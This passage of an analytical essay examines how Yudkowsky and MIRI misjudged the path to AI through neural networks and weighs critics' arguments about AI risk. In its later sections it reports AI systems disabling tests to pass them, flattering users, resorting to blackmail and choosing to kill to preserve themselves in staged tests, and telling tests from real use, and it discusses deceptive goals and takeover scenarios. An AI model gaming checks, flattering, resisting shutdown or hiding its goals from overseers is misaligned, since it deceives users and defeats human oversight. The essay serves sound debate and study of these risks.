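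Patel then asked Yudkowsky whether he now expected progress to be more gradual. Yudkowsky said he leaned slightly more towards AI that would "hang around in a near human place", with strange results, and that GPT-4 had already stayed there longer than he had pictured. He also admitted that in 2012 he would not have named large language models as the way to powerful AI, or expected them to be so uncannily "semi-human".

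In what he called his "failure review", he thought the mistake had been predictable to some extent. AI was always going to gain its abilities in some order. He had found it much easier to picture the end, when a machine has all of them, than the middle, when it has only some, so he had spent too little time thinking about the middle.

He said only that he could not "justly have predicted" the human-like character of language models from what he knew in 2012. That may be right, since nobody had yet trained anything like GPT-3. He blamed his other mistake, neglecting the stages between existing AI and general intelligence, on a bias in his own thinking. This admission is more useful, because someone with that bias will skip those stages whatever method of building AI they have in mind. The bias also explains why he could not give Ngo any predictions he had made before 2015 about what AI would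 do on the way to general intelligence.

### What he told Patel he had not changed

When Patel asked Yudkowsky how much all this had changed his model of intelligence, he said, "Very little." He still expected a rapid takeoff once AI became better than people at building AI systems, and he thought GPT-4 had not reached that point. Yudkowsky shrugged when Patel asked how long AI would stay near human level before the takeoff.

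Patel suggested that a long period with AI near human level might help, because people could use these systems for research on AI safety. Yudkowsky called this the "nightmare application" because an AI that does this research needs a dangerous combination of knowledge about AI design, how people think and how computer security fails. He also thought people would be unable to check its answers. He pointed out that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano. They still couldn't tell who was right, even though both men were human and, he believed, honest, and he thought it would be harder to check the work of an alien mind that might be lying.

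Yudkowsky also conceded that he had underestimated how human these systems would seem, but he still denied that they were human underneath. Patel thought that a model trained on human writing would start with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actor, who can play a character convincingly without becoming that character. A language model learns to imitate everyone on the internet and to switch between them within a few lines, which no human has to do. He granted that training on human text might make a good outcome ten times likelier than training with no human influence, but said this meant "0% instead of 0%".

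### A different kind of failure

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of 2023 is the TED talk he gave that April. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says that he more or less founded the field of AI safety and that he tried to start early so that there would be less of a rush later. He also says, "I consider myself to have failed". He was talking about his work, because the safety research he wanted did not get done in time. That failure does not imply that his forecasts were wrong, though people sometimes quote the line as an admission that they were.

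In the talk, he guessed that something smarter than humanity would arrive after zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer. In 2008 he had estimated that about ten insights were missing, though one or two might be enough. The two estimates may not count the same things, but only the newer one allows that no further insight may be needed.

Bouchard cited this talk as an especially clear case of Yudkowsky saying that deep learning was on the verge of general AI, and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed never to have explained his change of mind. The first claim is a little too strong, since Yudkowsky said that nobody could calculate the date, and two more breakthroughs the size of transformers might take decades. In the second, Bouchard overlooks the interviews with Fridman and Patel from the previous few weeks, though these contain only a few minutes on the subject and leave out Yudkowsky's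 earlier change of mind between 2008 and 2016.

### His colleagues at MIRI

Rob Bensinger conceded in 2023 that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match people at science in general. He said this was a reason to revise some of their thinking about AI, but he firmly denied that MIRI's argument for AI being dangerous had ever depended on machines being bad at language.

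Bensinger's version gives an order of events, so it is easier to check than most of Yudkowsky's remarks. They expected broad scientific ability to come before fluent conversation, or at about the same time, but it came later. Their expectation fits the older picture of a machine that learns how the world works before it learns to talk about it. Language models learned to talk first and picked up much of their knowledge of the world in the process.

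Nate Soares mainly revised his view of MIRI's plan, which was to work out how to make AI safe before anyone could build it. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he wrote that he no longer thought this feasible without an uncharacteristically impressive feat of theory. He argued that safety work tends to produce insights into how to make AI more capable, and that someone nearby will always use them, so safety research will always be catching up.

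Soares also wrote that AI engineering now consists of building enormous networks and training them on enormous amounts of data, "not about comprehending minds". In describing what happened this way, he abandons Yudkowsky's 2008 premise that builders would need to understand a mind to make one. A commenter on *AI as a science* objected that Soares had gone too far the other way by treating parameters, data and computing power as interchangeable raw materials, as if the details of each taught engineers nothing about how the resulting mind works. The objection has some merit, since Hoffmann and colleagues improved on GPT-3 by studying such details, though their findings are far from the theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky had in mind.

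By 2025 MIRI had made the unevenness of AI skills part of its own case. *The Problem*, its summary of its position, advises people to stop thinking of "human-level" AI and to expect weak AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. The advice was sound, though by then anyone with a chatbot could see this mix. The summary also argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. Human brains could not grow much larger, because the birth canal can only widen so far before it interferes with walking upright, whereas a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. This argument works only if size matters a good deal, which Yudkowsky had doubted in 2008.

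Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes this thesis as the "one easy call" about a technology that is otherwise hard to foresee. On the book's website, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* says the title is not meant to express complete certainty, but calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2025 that building superhuman AI soon would be a death sentence if developers used "anything remotely like modern methods", because such systems are grown and not crafted. Yudkowsky's argument now depends partly on AI being built with a method that the Singularity Institute, which he founded, did not expect to succeed.

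| Who and when | What they conceded | Kind of miss | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky to Fridman, March 2023 | Stacking transformer layers went further than he thought it would | Method | He did not say it would go all the way |
| Yudkowsky to Patel, March 2023 | He would not have named language models in 2012 | Method | His model of intelligence, nearly unchanged |
| The same interview | AI is staying near human level longer, and seems more human, than he pictured | Path | A rapid takeoff once AI builds better AI than people can |
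| Yudkowsky at TED, April 2023 | He failed to get safety work done in time | None; a failed effort, not a failed forecast | Present methods will not produce a friendly superintelligence |
| Bensinger, 2023 | Fluent language came before general scientific ability | Path | MIRI's case never relied on machines being bad at language |
| Soares, 2023 | Safety research can't be finished before the capabilities arrive | Safety, and in the pessimistic direction | A warning that untested plans for safety will fail |

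Nobody in the table concedes that making AI safe has turned out easier than they expected, and the one revision about safety makes the outlook worse. Critics who think the early writers exaggerated the danger will find this suspicious, since honest forecasters usually err in both directions. The writers can answer that events have tested their views about method and path, but the main test of their views about safety has not happened.

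### Was it only the timing?

Gwern Branwen gave the most generous account of the miss in a 2023 LessWrong comment. He wrote that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work, and had mainly objected that nobody could see inside them or make them safe. In Branwen's view, Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as did Branwen himself and practically everyone else on LessWrong who had looked at neural networks, because in 2008 such networks had seemed a colossally long way off. He made an exception only for Shane Legg, and said even Legg had been wrong about the importance of neuroscience. Branwen acknowledged that timing was a large thing to get wrong by alluding to the old joke about asking Mrs Lincoln how she liked the play, apart from the assassination.

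Other LessWrong members have said nearly the opposite, that Yudkowsky was most right about timing. One recalled that Yudkowsky expected general AI within the lifetimes of people then living, when only one of about a dozen AI experts, Jürgen Schmidhuber, agreed with him. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky took the arrival of general AI seriously before most of his contemporaries but was late to recognise that neural networks would lead to it.

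Giving each approach its own date shows that Branwen's "timing" includes method. Someone in 2008 might have expected hand-designed AI in 2030 and AI from neural networks in 2100. If neural networks got there in 2030, that person would have been wrong about method, because a forecast of method is a forecast of which approach arrives first. They could still say their only mistake was being 70 years out about neural networks. The expected order was also the part of the forecast that people acted on. The Singularity Institute spent its early years on designs because it thought designs would come first.

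Another LessWrong member, who had long favoured neural networks, made a related objection to the defence that Yudkowsky preferred other approaches because they would be safer. The member wrote that this preference is of little use if no other approach ever had a chance of working. The objection assumes that none did, but nobody has shown this, and the failure of other methods so far does not prove it. Still, MIRI's own search for a safer alternative to gradient descent had largely failed.

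Misjudging the timing also doesn't explain why the early writers misjudged the path AI would take. Someone who had known in 2008 that neural networks would produce human-level AI in the 2020s might still have expected it to do science before it could chat, and to stay in a laboratory until it surpassed everyone. Branwen seems to have recognised this, because he ended his comment by saying that 2023 did not look like anyone had expected until recently.

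### Scott Aaronson, a sceptic who was also wrong

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had doubted that AI was coming soon, made the most searching admission. In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009, he said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that his "uncertainty was in the exponent" and it might plausibly take thousands of years. Yudkowsky was incredulous. In December 2023, after people on Twitter had dug up the recording to make fun of him, Aaronson admitted the mistake in *On being wrong about AI* and tried to work out what he should have done differently.

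Aaronson began by saying in his own defence that Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen the scaling of neural networks either, and seemed to have been waiting for someone to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence, which never happened. Hardly any AI experts had foreseen it. Aaronson counted Ray Kurzweil among the few who had, but found it hard to believe that Kurzweil had a sound method, because he attached absurdly precise dates to his other predictions. One of Aaronson's readers summed up the 2009 conversation by telling him that he had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones.

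Aaronson says that even with hindsight, he knows of no principle that would have let him predict what happened. Researchers still can't explain deep learning well enough to say which abilities will appear at which model size, so progress has come almost entirely from trying things. This directly challenges anyone who claims credit for having predicted it.

Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, went further in a reply to the essay. He wrote that in 2010 researchers believed they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that the theory suggested such progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. By his account, someone who knew more of the theory would have made a worse forecast. Belkin concluded that the field had overestimated both its theoretical understanding and the complexity of the human brain.

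The same LessWrong member who had favoured neural networks thought there had been a principle, or at least a good clue. The clue was that the brain is a large neural network that works, which left open whether engineers could find anything comparable. He changed his mind between 2010 and 2014, when he realised that gradient descent was a far better search method than people had assumed. People had worried that it would get stuck, like a walker who only goes downhill and ends up in the nearest hollow instead of the deepest valley. That worry made sense for small networks, but a network with many more weights than it needs has so many directions to move in that one of them nearly always leads further down.

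Branwen claimed no special insight and said he had followed the research more closely than others and collected examples of larger networks doing better. Together, these accounts suggest that the evidence was available by the mid-2010s to people who looked for it, but that in 2008 there was little to go on except the analogy with the brain. If so, what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 is easier to excuse than what he still believed in 2021.

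In 2014, six years before GPT-3, Aaronson realized that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this, but assumed they had a good reason he didn't know about, so he dropped the idea.

AI progress continued to surprise experts long after GPT-3. Ernie Davis, an AI researcher who replied to the essay, said that in 2010, 2016 and 2019 he had not foreseen the boom. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, looked at several measures of whether experts had expected the progress of 2022 and 2023 and concluded that most had not. It urged them to record their forecasts for 2024 and 2025.

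### Two ways to skip the middle

Aaronson thought he had used his uncertainty badly, not that he should have been less uncertain. He had asked for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, never from those who expected things to stay the same. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in 2009 he thought general AI was between 10 and 10,000 years away and equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000). He would then have given it a one in three chance of arriving within a century, and about a one in twenty chance of arriving by 2023. Those are not small chances for something that would change everything. But he treated the possibility that it could take thousands of years as a reason to think about something else.

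Aaronson's mistake was in effect to assume that nothing would change, and Yudkowsky's was to skip to the point where everything had. Neither spent much time imagining a world in which machines write decent essays and people still have jobs. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* says that ten years earlier many people probably did not expect progress to be gradual enough for something like ChatGPT to exist well before AI transforms the world, though this seems obvious in hindsight. It suggests writing detailed scenarios, because they raise questions that people miss when they reason about growth rates. Any such scenario will be wrong in most of its details, and Yudkowsky made a similar point to Patel when he said that each extra detail in a hopeful scenario makes it less probable. But a forecaster can learn from writing a scenario without believing it, and it is hard to write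 one about the 2020s without asking what AI will be able to do before it transforms the world.

Aaronson accepted the correction but not Yudkowsky's conclusion. He had recently given a 2% chance that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He joked that he had rigorously taken the geometric mean of the 50% that his friends in Yudkowsky's circle might consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might (√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022). In the same essay he repeated his explanation from the week before that the 2% applied only to the classic story of a machine pursuing some strange goal, and that he thought a catastrophe in which AI played some part was much more likely.

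In 2023, many of Aaronson's academic colleagues were confident that language models would soon plateau as developers ran out of internet text to train them on. They thought such models might automate most office work but would only put old ideas "into a statistical blender" and never produce a fundamentally new one. Aaronson wrote that he didn't know whether they were right. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which researchers found with AI in November 2026, counts strongly against them.

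## Whether the missed forecast weakens the case for AI risk

Yudkowsky admitted in 2023 that neural networks had gone further than he expected, and said this had hardly changed his view of the danger. Several critics think it should have. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Yudkowsky and his colleagues worked out the case for AI risk when they expected people to design AI by hand, including its goals.
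2. Developers instead train AI on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward the answers they like.
3. A system trained in this way gets its goals, if it has any, by a different route.
4. So the chance that those goals are disastrous should be different too.
5. MIRI's conclusion has stayed the same, which suggests that the evidence never had much to do with it.

The fourth step doesn't establish whether the danger grew or shrank, and MIRI's staff think it grew. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and his later estimates are far higher. So his conclusion did change, though he also had other reasons for pessimism, such as the slow progress of safety research.

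### Grown, not crafted

Clara Collier, who worries about superintelligent AI herself, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk* in *More Was Possible* (2025). She credits Yudkowsky with admitting that he was wrong about neural networks, but complains that he and Soares discuss them at length and then reach the same conclusions he had reached by 2008.

Collier's main example is Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers grow modern AI rather than craft it. A programmer can't open a network's weights and write in a rule about honesty, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect these systems to end up with strange goals that nobody chose. Collier points out that in 2006, when Yudkowsky thought people would craft AI, he also expected it to have strange goals. She argues that if he expects the same result either way, the way people build AI can't be the reason for it.

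Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), whose title uses the book's initials. Collier had described the old argument as a fear that an AI's values would suddenly shift while it improved itself. Harms remembers a different argument, that nobody knew how to write down the right values or a process that would arrive at them. He gives several reasons why the book discusses present systems, including that readers know ChatGPT and that such systems show how little researchers understand about what they build.

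Collier's objection isn't decisive, because someone can expect two methods to fail for different reasons. A doctor, for example, may think one drug is too weak for a patient and another too toxic. But Collier is right that "grown, not crafted" can't be the reason Yudkowsky first reached his conclusion. This matters because people tend to check an argument less carefully when they already believe its conclusion.

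Harms also reports a recent remark by Yudkowsky which shows that his view has changed more than Collier acknowledges. The old worry was that an AI would have almost the right values, such as caring about love, happiness and novelty but not about music or freedom. Yudkowsky now thinks current methods are too crude to get that close. He expects training to produce goals that look roughly right on the training examples but lead to very different outcomes when a powerful system pursues them in new conditions. This replaces one of the main reasons in the old case with a claim about how gradient descent works, which evidence can count against.

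### The chess analogy

In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, after Yarrow Bouchard had quoted Collier's review, MIRI's Duncan Sabien said the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was "never a crux". He stressed that he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky. As he understands the argument, any AI able to end wars or greatly extend human life must be very good at getting its way in the world. On this argument, it is far easier to build such an AI that doesn't care about people than one that does, whatever method is used. He reads Yudkowsky as warning that building one that cares would be hard even with parts the builders thoroughly understood. Sabien thinks the problem has become harder because developers don't understand the systems they now train.

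He compared Yudkowsky's wrong guesses to guesses about the middle of a chess game against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict where the pieces will be after twenty moves.

The comparison is correct about Stockfish because people know a great deal about Stockfish. They know how strong it is from thousands of games. Chess ratings turn a difference of *d* points between two players into an expected score for the stronger one:

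*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

An 800-point Elo lead gives an expected score of 0.99, and Stockfish's lead over an ordinary player is much larger. People also know that Stockfish is trying to win, whereas an equally strong program set up by a coach to encourage beginners might lose to you on purpose. The rules also stop you from asking another program for help or switching your opponent off.

Now suppose a stranger sits down at the board and you know only that the stranger is extremely clever. To predict the result, you would also need to know that the stranger's advantage is large enough for this game, that the stranger wants something you can't both have, and that you can't stop playing or get help.

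Yudkowsky and Soares settle much of the first point by definition, since their book is about AI that is better than humanity at nearly everything. Collier doubts even this, because she thinks taking over the world depends on more than intelligence. In her reply to Harms, she says biologists have told her that the bioengineering feats in MIRI's stories would take many slow experiments in the real world. The second point depends on what goals training gives a system, so deep learning matters there. Sabien said the type of AI matters to the outcome only insofar as some type "might make reliable alignment possible at all", but that exception covers most of the critics' questions.

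Another participant replied that Sabien had defended a weaker claim than the one in the book's title. The participant said that AI could be unsafe without killing everyone, could win and then make a deal with people, or could want nothing and remain a tool. They argued that nobody can rule out these possibilities without knowing how the actual machines work, and that it was reasonable to trust MIRI less on that subject after its poor predictions. Bouchard agreed that the whole debate depends on whether deep learning differs from human thinking in a way that leads to extinction.

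Sabien answered that people should be careful about relying on what they can imagine. He also found it strange to ask critics of a new and powerful technology to prove it dangerous when nobody asks its builders to prove it a good idea. This is a strong case for caution, but it doesn't show that extinction is more likely. He added that current systems were confirming MIRI's predictions about deception, hacking and goals that break down under pressure. That is a more direct answer, but by giving it he accepts that the behaviour of current systems is relevant.

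### Would training on human text produce human-like goals?

Quintin Pope, who works on how values form in people and in AI, published the most technical version of the critics' case a week after GPT-4's release. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) responds to Yudkowsky's appearance on the Bankless podcast. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%.

Yudkowsky pictured the space of possible minds as a huge sphere with humanity in one tiny part, so a mind picked from elsewhere would be nothing like ours. Pope replied that developers don't pick from the whole sphere, because only a few learning methods work well and most of the available training data is human writing. He argued that the successful methods resemble the brain's, which combine a lot of prediction with a little learning from reward. He also cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image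 network with nearly 30 million weights while letting only 40 numbers vary independently, which suggests that training explores a very small part of the space.

The experiment supports only part of Pope's conclusion. It shows that networks trained in similar ways may differ from one another much less than their size suggests, but they could all resemble one another without resembling people. Pope's argument also depends on human text making the networks human-like, and Yudkowsky responds to that with his comparison to an actor, who can play a character without becoming that character.

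Pope's objection to Yudkowsky's use of evolution is stronger. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection rewarded people's ancestors only for having descendants, yet produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. He expects AI training to go wrong in the same way, rewarding one thing and producing a system that wants another. Pope answers that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly. It shaped the brain's learning process and reward system, and each person then learned values from experience. He compares this to trying to get a plane to a particular airport by choosing only the shape of its body before take-off. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. A language model also has a concept of human values for training to work with, whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness.

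Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, repeat the objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. As an example, they write that a person raised where everyone thinks charging interest on loans is immoral will very probably come to think so too. But that person has a human brain, with inherited tendencies to feel shame and want approval, and the dispute is about whether a network learns morality in the same way.

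Pope's objection makes evolution much weaker evidence that training will produce bad goals, but it doesn't show that training will produce good ones. It also creates an awkward contrast for Yudkowsky, who now relies heavily on the similarity between evolution and gradient descent. In 2008 he accepted that evolution could produce intelligence without understanding it, but didn't extend this to neural networks.

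On the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't call it difficult to align an AI with "our basic notions of morality". His example of a difficult task was to copy a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope objected that no human has values centred on one such task, and that developers succeed in teaching a behaviour roughly in proportion to how many examples of it they have. They have many examples of people being helpful and supervising AI, but no examples of anyone copying a strawberry. Pope would train an AI on broad goals, such as following instructions and avoiding disruption, and then have it work on the strawberry in many steps under human supervision.

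That seems a sensible way to use an AI about as capable as its supervisors. But the strawberry task is a useful test because no human can do it. An AI that could do it would be working beyond its examples, and its supervisors might not be able to tell a safe step from a dangerous one.

### The dispute over what GPT-4 learned

Two years before the Mechanize essay, Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), made a narrower argument. It is a good test case because it compares particular old texts with a particular new system. Barnett separates three achievements:

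- **Understanding.** Somewhere inside, the AI has an accurate picture of what people value.
- **Specifying.** People have something they can consult that tells them how good or bad any outcome is.
- **Caring.** The AI acts to bring about the good outcomes.

Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. He argues that one part of the problem, specifying those values, has turned out easier than MIRI said. He says MIRI's writers expected this to be hard because human values are so complicated, yet anyone can now describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. GPT-4 also usually does what users mean, not just what they literally say. He thinks MIRI's writers should therefore be somewhat more hopeful.

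The older texts support him up to a point. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a person who wishes for their mother, trapped in a burning building, to be further from its centre. The wish comes true when she is thrown out of the building. Yudkowsky argued that the person also wanted her alive and unhurt, and that a safe wish would have to include every such judgement. The wish goes wrong because it is incomplete, and GPT-4 would have understood what the person meant.

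Soares told a similar story in a 2017 talk, taken from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this fairly realistic for a fictional picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said the critical work included learning the right objective and connecting it properly to the part of the system that acts. Barnett is therefore right that MIRI described two problems.

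But a 2017 version of MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, fits the institute's defence well. It says that developers must build a system to pursue their intentions, not just make it clever enough to work them out. In the same passage, MIRI calls it implausible to write out human intentions by hand, but suggests that a machine could learn them from data, as programs learn to recognise cats. So MIRI had already suggested the kind of solution that Barnett sees in GPT-4.

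The old texts were most misleading about timing. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Barnett guesses that MIRI didn't expect machines to understand language until shortly before they became superhuman, too late for that understanding to help with safety. That would explain why early stories about AI had so many literal-minded genies and no helpful assistants.

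### What MIRI's researchers replied

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and getting anything into them reliably is the hard part. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well use them but would be no closer to working. He said the old essays are easy to misread because "we did not expect GPT-4 to happen," so nobody had taken care to rule out Barnett's interpretation.

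Barnett replied, correctly, that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim about understanding that Barnett had explicitly said he wasn't making. But Yudkowsky's point about preferences also applies to specifying values, since a correct list of what is good doesn't make anyone follow it.

Soares engaged more closely with the claim about specifying values. He said the hard part had always been to name a goal that stays good when a superintelligence pursues it as far as it can, not to know that you should call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He added that ordinary people can't name such a goal directly either. Barnett asked him for a test that humans could pass and models would still fail by 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should aim for. He didn't expect the next generation of models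 to suggest an indirect answer, such as whatever humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. He said this tested his point only loosely, but it was more specific than most of what either side offered.

Rob Bensinger conceded that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment, which means getting a system to adopt the intended goal at all. His concession is about how MIRI explained its views, but it helps Barnett's case because readers can judge a forecast only by its wording.

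### Why caring might be harder than understanding

A commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, apparently Bensinger, explained why an AI might learn facts about human values without adopting them. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs, because an AI that reasons badly about biology will probably reason badly about economics too, and training corrects it. But an AI can have terrible goals and still reason very well about both subjects.

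A critic answered that training can also correct bad goals, because developers choose the loss and can penalise cruelty as easily as a wrong answer about chemistry. The reply was that developers can penalise only what the system does. Suppose one AI wants to help people, and another wants to calculate digits of pi but expects that acting helpfully now will let it calculate more of them later. If both give the same answer to every training example, they have the same loss, and gradient descent does not favour the first over the second.

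Which of the two training would actually find depends on which goals a network picks up most easily. Another participant argued that understanding human values doesn't settle this either. Suppose, as a simplification, that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training finds it. If the wanted goal takes *a* bits and a harmful rival takes *b*, the odds in favour of the rival are 2^(*a* − *b*). With invented numbers:

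| The network's knowledge of the world | Bits for the wanted goal | Bits for the rival | Odds in favour of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1,000 | 990 | 1,024 to 1 |
| Good, and both goals are easier to describe | 20 | 10 | 1,024 to 1 |
| Good, and the wanted goal gains more | 12 | 10 | 4 to 1 |

In the middle row, the AI understands human values far better than before, but the danger is the same. Barnett's optimism requires something like the bottom row, where training on human writing makes human values unusually easy for the AI to adopt compared with other goals. That is plausible, because people write about their values constantly. But GPT-4's good answers to moral questions show only that the network can describe the intended goal, which is true in both rows.

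In a reply that appears to be his, Yudkowsky called the arrival of AI through deep learning a "huge update against alignment success" because the networks are so opaque. He called the central place of language models a small update in favour, because sentences in human language, which people could read, might become an essential part of how AI thinks. So he accepts that human text helps, but he and Barnett disagree about how much it helps compared with the harm done by opacity. Neither gave a way to measure either effect.

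### How trained models misbehave

On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list recent cases of AI misbehaviour and say these are just what we would expect if AI had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues go through the list and reply that every behaviour on it is humanlike. For example, chatbots have praised Hitler, but so have people.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, regularly cheated on programming tasks. Models have rewritten or disabled the tests meant to check their code. A model that can write good programs surely knows that its user wants one that works, so this is the clearest case of a system that knows what people want and does something else. It favours MIRI over anyone who hoped that understanding what people want would be enough. But it doesn't suggest anything alien, because the developers rewarded passing tests and students cheat in the same way.

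After an update in 2025, ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic. In a reply to another reviewer of the book, Harms says this came directly from training on human approval. He argues that a system which learns what raters like to hear will tell them that, even when it isn't true or good for them, and that slaveholders who trained an AI this way would have taught it to defend slavery. This supports MIRI against Pope, who had written that avoiding such failures comes down to not rewarding AI for bad actions. Pope allowed that this wouldn't be easy, and ChatGPT's raters seem to have rewarded flattery without meaning to. But Collier also has a point that the motive is easy to understand, since flattery keeps users coming back and makes money.

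MIRI has long argued that an AI with almost any goal will resist being shut down, and some test results match that prediction. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in tests, and several companies' models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic had made up. These results are weaker evidence than they sound, because researchers designed the situations and the models had been trained on many stories in which machines turn on their makers.

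Calling these behaviours human is less reassuring than Barnett and colleagues suggest. A commenter on their essay pointed out that an ordinary person who became superintelligent might also be a disaster, because people have selfish aims that others don't share. If trained systems copy human motives, they can learn to blackmail people as well as to be kind. The evidence so far weakens the claim that AI systems are alien more than it weakens the claim that they are dangerous.

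Barnett and colleagues also cite the good behaviour of current AI. Millions of people use it every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting against humanity. Barnett and colleagues compare MIRI's suspicion to wondering whether a co-worker who brings biscuits to the office means to poison everyone. But people trust such a co-worker because they know a great deal about human beings. Harms thinks no existing AI is aligned, and that current models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm.

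If Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour as evidence for their view, they must count good behaviour as evidence against it, though not necessarily with equal weight. Suppose that a model with bad goals would misbehave in 30% of tests and a model with good goals in 3%. One bad result then multiplies the odds of bad goals by 0.30/0.03, or 10, while one clean result multiplies them by 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72. Ten clean results, if independent, divide the odds by about 26, which is a good reason for optimism. But if a model with bad goals can tell when it is being tested and behaves well because of it, its misbehaviour rate in tests falls towards 3%, and clean results are almost no evidence about its goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so clean results are losing some of their value as evidence.

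### One try or many

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument that people get only one try, because developers can test their methods only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and the methods have to work once AI is strong enough to do so.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line. They compare AI to Microsoft, which is too powerful to switch off like a tool but can't take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range while people find and correct problems, and they say models became much more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Collier likewise thinks the book's argument depends on a sudden break between today's AI and the dangerous kind, though Yudkowsky denies this.

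Harms replied with the analogy of an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers' experience building spacecraft would help them deflect it, but they would still have only one chance. He is right that people can have relevant experience and still get only one decisive attempt. He also suggests that a weak AI might hold off on attempting a takeover because it would fail, in which case the first AI to try could be the first one able to succeed.

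The missed forecast weakens MIRI's case most on how much time people would have to prepare. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein almost at once. Instead, AI has spent years between the two, and researchers have used that time to study systems that cheat, flatter and occasionally resist their instructions. His old view allowed little time for such practice. The practice doesn't remove the final step, but it gives people more chance to prepare for it. Someone who put the risk near certainty without expecting that practice should now put it somewhat lower, unless other bad news has offset this.

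Collier told Harms that she would have agreed with a book claiming "an unacceptably high chance" that everyone might die, but she rejects the claim that no current plan can work. In his reply to the other reviewer, Harms says that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is probably making a mistake. He explains that their confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding any. Other people can't easily check that experience, so anyone who adopts their confidence is deferring to them, and Yudkowsky's record of forecasts becomes relevant again.
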